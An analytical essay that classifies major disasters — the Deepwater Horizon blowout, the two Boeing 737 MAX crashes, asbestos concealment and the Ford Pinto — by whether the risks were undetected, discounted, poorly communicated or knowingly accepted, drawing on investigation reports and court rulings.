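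The *Deepwater Horizon* had finished drilling, and a smaller, cheaper rig was due to prepare the well for production. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the drilling mud in the well with seawater, which is about 40 percent lighter. This would cut the pressure at the bottom by roughly 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi), and the seawater and remaining mud together would be too light to hold back the oil.

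BP planned to add a second cement plug higher up, but only after the crew had removed the mud. Until then, the well depended on the cement at the bottom. If that leaked, the crew could close the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed.

### A cement job designed around one danger

On 9 April the rock near the bottom cracked and mud leaked into it. The crew plugged the cracks, and BP stopped the well 1,840 feet short of its planned depth. John Guide, who led BP's wells team onshore, later called this kind of leak "the No. 1 risk". If cement leaked into the rock the same way, the gap around the casing might stay open.

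BP therefore asked for a cement job that would put little pressure on the rock. Halliburton used a small amount of cement, lightened it with nitrogen bubbles and pumped it slowly. Some of BP's choices differed greatly from normal practice or its own plans.

| | Normal practice or BP's plan | At Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Mud circulated first, to clean the hole | 2,760 barrels | About 350 barrels |
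| Height of cement above the highest oil or gas | 1,000 feet | 500 feet |
| Centralizers, which keep the casing in the middle of the hole | 16 or more | 6 |

BP was short of centralizers because its supplier had only six of the preferred type, not because the rock was fragile. A computer simulation run by Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, suggested that with only six, cement might flow up one side of the casing and leave mud on the other. BP flew out 15 more, but Guide distrusted their design because parts could come off and jam the casing. He also objected that installing them would take ten hours. His colleague Brett Cocales wrote that the team would "probably be fine" without them and that Guide was right about the "risk/reward equation".

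BP's engineers did compare risks one decision at a time, but they apparently never added up the effect of all these decisions on the cement. BP also changed its plan for leaving the well several times in the last eight days, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found no evidence of a formal risk assessment of those changes. The commission's more detailed *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) concluded that BP had no process for making sure that time-saving measures did not raise the overall risk.

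BP's fear of leaks also determined how it judged the finished cement job. A team from the oilfield services company Schlumberger was waiting on the rig to examine the cement with acoustic instruments. BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April because no fluid had leaked into the rock during pumping. The absence of leaks was good evidence that the rock had not cracked again, but weak evidence that the cement had sealed the gap. The leaks had become what Barry Turner called a "decoy", a known problem that distracts people from another danger.

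However, the acoustic test might not have saved the well. It works poorly before cement has fully cured, and it cannot check the cement inside the bottom of the casing. The oil appears to have passed through that cement. It is also unclear whether more centralizers would have helped, because investigators never established exactly why the cement failed.

BP's engineers discounted the risk of a bad cement seal. They knew that some of their choices made one more likely, but Cocales expected a good cement job. His email could be read as knowing acceptance, but accepting a somewhat higher chance of a bad seal is very different from accepting a blowout.

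### The cement tests that BP did not see

Foamed cement has to keep its bubbles small and separate until it sets. If they merge, the cement can become porous. Halliburton tested the Macondo mixture twice in February, and both tests showed that it was unstable. Gagliano sent BP the less severe result on 8 March, attached to an email that did not mention the problem. There is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at the result. Halliburton apparently never sent the worse one.

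In mid-April the laboratory tested the cement again, with better information about conditions in the well, and it failed again. The staff then doubled the sample's preparation time to three hours and ran another test, which arguably suggested that the cement would be stable. The test takes 48 hours and seems to have begun at about 2 a.m. on 18 April, so it probably had about an hour left to run when Halliburton finished pumping the cement at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April. BP received the result six days after the blowout.

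For BP this was a transmission failure. Its contractor had the evidence, and BP received only one bad result, in a form that only a specialist would have recognised as a warning. BP still deserves some of the blame, because it had its own cementing expert and little experience with foamed cement in this kind of job.

Halliburton discounted the risk. Its staff had three bad test results and pumped the cement anyway, possibly without waiting for the test that might have justified going ahead. The Chief Counsel's team found little sign that anyone senior had supervised the work or reviewed the data properly, which suggests inattention more than a decision to accept the risk.

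### The negative pressure test

BP still had a chance to find the fault with a negative pressure test, which was the only test at Macondo that checked the cement at the bottom of the well. In this test, the crew puts seawater in part of the well to imitate the effect of removing the mud. It opens a pipe at the surface until the pressure falls to zero, then closes the pipe and waits. If the pressure stays at zero, the cement is holding.

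The crew began the negative pressure test at 5 p.m. on 20 April. At first it could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 psi, and when it closed the pipe, the pressure jumped to 1,262 psi. Fluid was leaking past a rubber seal in the blowout preventer, so the crew tightened the seal and tried again. On the next two attempts, the pressure dropped to zero but then rose, to 773 psi the first time and 1,400 psi the second.

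Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed the 1,400 psi reading to a "bladder effect". According to a BP trainee who was there, Anderson said heavy mud above the rubber seal was pressing on it, and the seal was passing this pressure on to the drill pipe. Donald Vidrine, one of BP's two senior men on the rig, asked for the test to be repeated using the kill line, a separate pipe leading to the same part of the well. The crew left the kill line open for 30 minutes and nothing flowed out, but the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi.

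Both pipes led to the same fluid, so their readings should have matched. If mud had been squeezing that fluid through the seal, the kill line should have shown the pressure too. Some of the mixture BP had used to separate the mud from the seawater had leaked down past the seal, and it may have clogged the kill line. BP had made this untried mixture from two leftover fluids designed to plug cracks in rock. Using them up in the well allowed BP to dump them at sea instead of paying to treat them as hazardous waste onshore.

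At 8 p.m. BP's well site leaders, in consultation with the crew, declared the negative pressure test a success. One of the two readings had failed, but they accepted the one that passed. The Chief Counsel's team called the bladder effect, the explanation given for the failed reading, "facially implausible".

The *Deepwater Horizon* crew was not supposed to continue until the well had passed a test. This rightly required them to show that the well was safe, whereas the engineers on *Challenger* and *Columbia* had to prove that something was wrong. The requirement did not help, because the people running the test also decided what counted as a pass, and BP had given them little guidance on the test.

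The people who accepted the test result discounted the risk, and there is unusually good evidence that they did not knowingly accept it. According to the National Commission, a senior Transocean colleague called at about 9:20 p.m. to ask about the test, and Anderson answered, "It went good." Everyone who accepted the result was also on the rig above the well, and Anderson was among those killed.

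### The last hour

From about 9 p.m. the instruments showed that oil and gas were entering the well. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes for an unrelated check, and the drill-pipe pressure rose by about 250 psi when it should have held steady or fallen. Nobody seems to have noticed. The crew was busy rerouting mud between tanks and had just heard that the cement was sound. Mud spewed onto the rig floor shortly after 9:40, and the first explosion followed at 9:49.

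Transocean had recently had a similar near miss but had not told this crew what it had learned, which was a failure to share information within one company. The lesson might have made the crew more suspicious, but they might still have trusted the test result, as everyone did.

### The blowout preventer

The preventer's last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Earlier investigators had found the pipe bent, but they assumed it had bent days after the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014), concluded that the pipe had buckled for reasons most of the industry still did not understand.

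The Board called the mechanism "effective compression". According to Hart Energy's *CSB Applies New Term to Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling*, it occurs when the pressure inside a pipe differs greatly from the pressure outside. In the first minutes of the blowout, the compression bent the pipe away from the centre of the preventer. *Buckled pipe at core of Macondo event says US Chemical Safety Board* (Offshore, 2014) reports that the ram closed that night, but because the pipe was off centre, the blades punctured it instead of cutting it cleanly.

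The risk of this kind of buckling was undetected. Nobody responsible for the rig seems to have had evidence of it, and the industry took four years to get an explanation. But the label "undetected" fits only if the hazard is defined this narrowly. Drillers already knew that preventers could fail, and the Chief Counsel's report lists several leaks in this one. If the hazard is defined as "the preventer may not work," then BP and Transocean discounted it.

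Even a perfect blowout preventer would not have saved the eleven men, because oil and gas had already passed it and were rushing up the pipe to the rig by the time the crew activated it. The buckling explains the 87 days of leaking oil much more than it explains the deaths.

### The court's finding against BP

In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, ruled that BP had been grossly negligent under the Clean Water Act, which sets the penalties for oil spills. He assigned BP 67 percent of the fault, Transocean 30 percent and Halliburton 3 percent, and found those two companies negligent but not grossly so. The ruling almost quadrupled the maximum fine BP faced for each barrel spilled.

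Barbier interpreted gross negligence under the Act as an extreme departure from proper care. A court can judge conduct by that standard without deciding what anyone believed. But Barbier also called BP reckless and wrote that its failures together showed a conscious disregard of known risks, which sounds much more like accepted risk.

Barbier's finding still falls short of the standard used here, because a court can find recklessness where a danger was so obvious that a person should have seen it, whether or not he did. The ruling also combines the acts of many employees, and it did not require any one person to know about the missing centralizers, the unstable cement and the 1,400 psi reading. The finding is strong evidence that BP's staff took risks they should not have taken, but it does not show that any of them expected the well to blow out.

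### Splitting the regulator and putting it back together

In 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. The Interior Department broke it up in 2010 and 2011, partly because of this conflict of interest. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety, and a third new body collected the revenue.

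In 2016 BSEE issued a well-control rule that tightened requirements for well design, cementing, monitoring and blowout preventers. The first Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019, after reports that the bureau had already granted 1,700 waivers from it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The Biden administration restored part of it in 2023. The new version kept a longer interval between preventer inspections, 21 days instead of 14 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

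In February 2026 BSEE proposed loosening the rule again. The proposal would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a preventer failure. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the whole package would save the industry about $434,000 over ten years. That is a small saving, and investigating failures is one of the few ways to discover a hazard like the buckling.

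On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration but kept revenue collection separate. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the regulator's structure. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* says investigators also found dangerous conflicts of interest in keeping leasing and safety together. NRDC is an environmental campaign group, but *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports similar warnings from people who had investigated the regulator at the time.

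The department is right about the immediate causes. No arrangement of bureaus would have gotten Halliburton's test results to BP's engineers. But when a company's staff explain away a failed test, an outside inspector may be the only person with the knowledge and authority to stop them. That inspector needs to be independent of anyone who wants the drilling to go ahead.

### Which barrier was the cause

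No single label fits this accident, because investigators emphasized different causes and the label depends on which one is chosen. The Chief Counsel's team named the cement as the root technical cause, which makes the disaster a transmission failure at BP and a discounted risk at Halliburton. The National Academies began with the decision to go ahead despite the pressure tests, which makes it a discounted risk on the rig. The Chemical Safety Board's work on the blowout preventer points to an undetected risk. Anyone who counts disasters by type, as researchers at ETH Zurich did with a sample that includes this one, first has to decide which cause to classify.

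If the accident had to be blamed on one failure, the pressure test would be the strongest candidate. It was the only check on the cement at the bottom of the well, and the crew could have prevented both the deaths and the spill by accepting the reading on the drill pipe gauge. The signs after 9 p.m. gave them another chance, but those signs were easier to miss than a reading that everyone had stopped to discuss.

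## Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes with different knowledge before each

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

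Hardly any MAX pilots knew that the MCAS software existed before the first crash. Between the two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, estimated how many more MAX planes would crash if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. The documents it quotes are strong evidence of what people knew, but the staff sometimes judge those people's motives more harshly than the documents support.

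### How MCAS worked and how it grew

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and mounted in a different place, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

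MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016 they extended it to low speeds, where it had to move the stabiliser further to have the same effect. The maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The early version also required a high g-force reading before it would act, but the low-speed version did not, so one bad sensor could now trigger it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

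MCAS could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They could stop it for good only by cutting the electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the MAX's safety issues.

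### Four seconds or ten

Boeing treated the pilots as the backup if MCAS went wrong. In its guidance, the FAA assumed that a pilot would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic".

The House committee found this result in at least six internal Boeing documents written between 2015 and 2018. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines, though the rules did not require Boeing to do so. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the test only in 2020, but had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

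Teal's answer misses the point, because this pilot did try to intervene. We can't tell from one slow reaction how often airline crews would fail, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially after Boeing made MCAS stronger. A real sensor failure would set off several other warnings at once, including violent shaking of the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not allowed for these distractions when it relied on the four-second figure.

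### Questions inside Boeing

In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an employee asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem and was told that it probably wasn't, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly how the Lion Air flight ended.

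Boeing therefore had records of the main elements of the accident two years before it happened, but no one seems to have connected them. After the 2016 redesign, the company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. It had also judged that a repeated false activation would be no worse than a single one.

Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved the redesign. Teal told the committee that he did not know at the time that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the engineers' advice. This was a failure to pass on information within Boeing, although a chief project engineer could easily have asked how many sensors the system used.

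### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. These "authorised representatives" know the aircraft well, but the company they are checking pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The employee who asked about faulty readings in June 2016 was also an authorised representative, and he raised his concerns only within Boeing.

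The international reviewers found that the FAA's limited involvement and poor understanding of MCAS kept it from assessing Boeing's work properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). They also found that too few FAA specialists worked on the project, Insurance Journal reports. According to Courthouse News, an inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not.

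### What Boeing hid from the training group

A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed to move from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

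In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved this. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

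Forkner may not have known about the redesign either. In November 2016, after flying a simulator, he told a colleague that MCAS now worked at low speeds and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". But he did not correct what he had told the FAA, and in January 2017 he asked it to leave MCAS out of its training report as well. The FAA required only computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

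The concealment shows that Boeing's staff expected the regulator to care about MCAS, not that they expected a crash. Forkner said he wanted to avoid simulator training, and he later boasted of the money he had saved the company.

Airlines and pilots knew even less. In August 2017 Boeing found that more than 80 percent of MAXs had a non-working alert, which was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell its customers about the problem. In 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

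On 28 October 2018 MCAS activated falsely on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed the next day. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches. The next crew counteracted MCAS more than twenty times without this information.

### A bulletin that did not name the system

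On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining how a faulty sensor could cause the nose to pitch down and telling pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure. The FAA made the instructions mandatory the next day. Neither the bulletin nor the FAA's order named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency.

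Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that an MCAS failure did not look to pilots like an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

On 27 November Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks. One official said the only thing worse than this tragedy would be another one.

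### The estimate of 15 crashes

In early December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. Its analysts assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, even with the new instructions. They predicted about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet. The House committee gives that lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.

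The FAA expected a fix for MCAS by July 2019, so the chance of a crash before then was more relevant than the chance over decades. The table gives a rough calculation, assuming a 30-year lifetime, an average of 400 MAXs in service until the fix, and the same risk for each aircraft in each year.

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the fix |
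|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.5 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 23 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 72 percent |

Under its assumption, the FAA expected MCAS to activate falsely on two or three flights before July, but it expected the pilots would almost certainly prevent a crash. This fits Tangel and Pasztor's (2019) report that the analysis showed a high chance of a similar emergency within months.

An official who believed the estimate could also have thought the MAX was still reasonably safe. By that estimate, MCAS would cause about one crash in 19 million flights if each aircraft made 2,000 flights a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes from all causes at one in 2.5 to 3 million flights.

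The analysis depended mostly on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle a false activation, which had little support. By then the Lion Air investigation had identified two flights with a false activation, one of which crashed, while the crew of the other needed help from a third pilot. Those crews had not seen the new instructions, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had no good evidence that 99 in 100 would succeed. The assumption was optimistic, although an FAA spokesman said that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they are conservative, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

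The second crash exposed another weakness in the plan. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Why the FAA kept the MAX flying

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that he had not seen MCAS's single sensor, its unassessed redesign and the broken alert as serious warning signs, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. He said he wasn't familiar with the details of the crash estimate. The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had seen it, so the estimate may never have reached some of the people who could have grounded the aircraft.

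New evidence did not change the decision. On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign, and that it had not tested in a simulator how a combination of failures would affect pilots. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA nevertheless found that Boeing had complied with the rules. That finding may well have been correct, but compliance did not mean the aircraft was safe. The same month, FAA officials told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

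Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes. In January it proposed that pilots should only have to read about MCAS, and told the FAA that the system did not affect flight safety. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned on 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, that reading might not be enough.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The agency told Fox Business (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*) that investigators had worked overnight on satellite data that might link the two accidents. It had already estimated the danger but apparently wanted proof of a common cause before stopping flights, so the burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to stop, as it had with *Challenger*.

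### The 2020 law and the criminal case

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical new design feature, it must check assumptions about how pilots will react.

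These rules address the failures that preceded the Lion Air crash. They would have done less to prevent the second crash, because by then the FAA knew about MCAS and was making doubtful assumptions of its own. An inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes an outside review that made 13 recommendations for improving how the FAA estimates risk.

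The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots must train in a simulator.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but deferred the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022.

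In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December. The department then agreed to drop the charge in return for payments and investments worth about $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Victims' families asked an appeals court to revive it. The charge concerned deception, so a conviction would not have shown that Boeing's managers expected a crash.

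### The verdict for each crash

Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing discounted the risk. Its engineers had the simulator result and had discussed the main ways MCAS could fail, but they trusted pilots to cope. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* traces the MAX crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings", whereas he considers the Aloha case an epistemic accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares Boeing with AI companies and attributes the crashes to normalization of deviance. That explanation fits the series of small design changes, but Boeing had nothing like NASA's years of safe landings despite damaged seals.

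Before the first crash, information did not reach everyone at the FAA who needed it, partly because people deliberately withheld it. Boeing's technical pilots kept information from the FAA's training group, and the FAA's flight-test staff knew about changes that its certification engineers were unaware of. Encouraging people to speak up would not have been enough, because some had decided to keep quiet.

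Before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing discounted the risk again, with much less excuse. It knew that MCAS had contributed to a fatal accident, and it still had the ten-second result in its files. No document the committee cites shows that Boeing's managers expected a second crash, although they had strong financial reasons not to examine the risk closely.

The FAA's second decision counts as discounted risk under the sorting rule, though it comes closer to accepted risk than any other in the cases so far. The agency's analysts gave their superiors a written estimate of future deaths, and its administrator later called that level of risk "unacceptable". The agency believed its instructions would protect passengers until July. It knowingly accepted a small risk but discounted the evidence that the risk was much larger. Officials who never saw the estimate belong under transmission failure, but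 the FAA has not said who they were.

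## Asbestos, the Ford Pinto and the Titan submersible: was the risk knowingly accepted?

None of the disasters described so far is a clear case of accepted risk. Edward Scolnick at Merck, Lawrence Mulloy at NASA and officials at the FAA came close, but they may all have thought the danger was small. Acceptance is hard to prove because it depends on what people believed, and people who expect to harm others seldom write it down. When they do, the documents may stay in a company's files for decades. The most incriminating letters from the asbestos industry were written in 1935 and came to light in 1977.

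### The amoral calculator

The "amoral calculator" model is still a common explanation for corporate disasters. In this model, a firm compares the profit from a dangerous product with what the harm will probably cost the firm, and knowingly accepts the risk if the profit is larger. Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation for NASA.

The victims' losses matter to such a firm only if somebody makes it pay for them. Suppose a product will do $100 million of damage in thirty years, the victims have a one-in-four chance of winning full compensation, and the firm discounts future costs by 5 percent a year. The expected bill is $25 million, which is worth about $5.8 million today. The firm would sell the product if its profit before compensation were higher than that.

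Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) study cases like this, in which deterrence is weak and harmful misconduct is profitable. They show that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties, including those aimed at the managers themselves. Heinrich Mückter's share of Grünenthal's profits is the sort of arrangement that should cause concern, because he received the money years before he went on trial.

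Some firms break safety rules because they calculate that it is cheaper than complying, but others do so because they think the rules are wrong or because they are badly run. A bigger fine should work best on the firms that calculate. Scholz (1997) reports that American workplaces became safer after inspectors fined them, but that the size of the fine made little difference. This is evidence against calculation as the explanation. The fines may all have been too small to matter, but it seems at least as likely that a fine of any size made managers look at a problem they had been neglecting.

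### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings and cloth. Breathing its dust for years can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that is sometimes fatal. In 1930 a British government inquiry found scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and Britain introduced rules on factory dust the next year.

American manufacturers followed this research and tried to keep it quiet. In 1935 an editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to publish an article on the subject. On 1 October Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, another large manufacturer. *Five Decades of Deceit*, a collection of excerpts on an asbestos law firm's website, quotes him as writing, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".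 Simpson added that the magazine had been "very decent" about not reprinting British articles on asbestosis. Brown replied two days later that he also wanted as little publicity as possible.

The companies also influenced the science. Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the insurer Metropolitan Life, published a study of asbestos workers in 1935. According to the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, he found scarring in 87 percent of the long-term workers, and at the industry's request he removed a statement that asbestosis could be fatal even without complications.

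A law firm sponsors the podcast, so the podcast has a reason to make the evidence look as damning as possible. But a judge who read the Simpson letters in the 1970s took a similar view. He found that the industry had made "a conscious effort" in the 1930s to play down the danger because it feared lawsuits, according to a 1978 news report reposted by Common Dreams (2024).

The 1935 letters prove concealment, but they don't quite prove that Simpson knowingly accepted the risk. He could have believed that the disease was real but rare, or that lawyers would exaggerate it. Grünenthal's managers also hid complaints about nerve damage, and that case still counted as discounted risk.

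The later evidence against Johns-Manville is stronger. Charles Roemer, who had worked for Unarco, a smaller manufacturer, testified about a meeting in the early 1940s with Vandiver Brown and his brother Lewis, the president of Johns-Manville. He said one of the brothers called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees that they had asbestosis. In the testimony quoted by the law firm Baron & Budd, Roemer asked whether Johns-Manville would let such men work until they dropped dead and was told, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way."

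Roemer was recalling a conversation from about forty years earlier, and he wasn't sure which brother had spoken. The remark might have been a grim joke. But Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor in Canada, later described much the same policy in writing. In 1949 he reported that X-rays showed asbestosis in men who were not yet disabled. He advised against telling them, so that they could live and work in peace and the company could keep benefiting from their experience. Smith later testified that he proposed a warning label for the company's products in the early 1950s, and that managers rejected it because it would hurt sales.

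By then Johns-Manville's managers had a diagnosis from their own doctor, and nothing suggests that they doubted it. More X-rays would not have changed their minds. This is the best-documented example of knowingly accepted risk among the cases here.

The verdict covers only asbestosis among the company's workers from the 1940s. Researchers did not firmly link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, until 1960, so Simpson cannot have accepted that risk in 1935. But he and Brown had helped to discourage the research and publicity that might have exposed it sooner.

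### The Ford Pinto memo

The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford put on sale in September 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could crush or puncture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* accused Ford of knowingly letting people burn to death because a safer car would have cost $11 more. Its main exhibit was a Ford memo from 1973 with these figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
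|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| **Cars and light trucks to modify** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

On these figures the change was not worth making. It would have broken even only if Ford's staff had valued a life at about $690,000.

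Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most people had misunderstood the purpose of Ford's memo, which looks like an amoral calculation. Ford's staff wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The figures covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, not just Pintos, and the leaks were from rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The value of $200,000 for a life came from the regulator. The memo could not have guided the Pinto's design, because the car had by then been on sale for more than two years.

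Schwartz also thought the death toll was much lower than people believed. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires. After a Ford manager complained, the trade publication WardsAuto presented Schwartz's findings as a correction to its earlier remark about exploding Pintos.

The memo does show a kind of acceptance, though of a different hazard. Ford's staff estimated that a rule would prevent 180 deaths and argued that it cost too much. But that is about one death for every 69,000 vehicles, and they argued this openly to a regulator that used the same method. Anyone who sets a speed limit or designs a car accepts some deaths, so counting that as accepted risk would put almost every product on the road in this category.

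### What Ford knew about the fuel tank

The case against Ford doesn't depend on the memo. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against the company for a burned passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The court cited crash tests in which the fuel tanks of Pinto prototypes had failed at about 20 miles an hour, and cheap fixes that Ford had not adopted. It also described an April 1971 report that recommended waiting until 1976 to add protection around the fuel tanks of all Ford's cars, which would save $20.9 million. The report is much better evidence than the memo because it concerned the part of the car at issue and Ford's own spending.

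Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, use original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They conclude that the Pinto was a routine product of separate departments within the company. They also think earlier accounts paid too little attention to the rest of the industry and to the law at the time.

Lee and Ermann's account is persuasive about the launch. Other small cars also had tanks behind the axle, and no federal standard yet covered leaks in rear-end collisions, so an engineer could see a tank fail a test and still think the Pinto was an ordinary small car. The account is less persuasive about April 1971, when somebody at Ford put a dollar figure on delay. Even then, the evidence the court described includes no estimate of how many people would burn.

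A criminal jury in Indiana acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980, after three teenagers died in a Pinto. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the trial that year, noted that Ford was accused of rushing to market a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Those limits would have made any extra protection unwelcome, whatever it cost.

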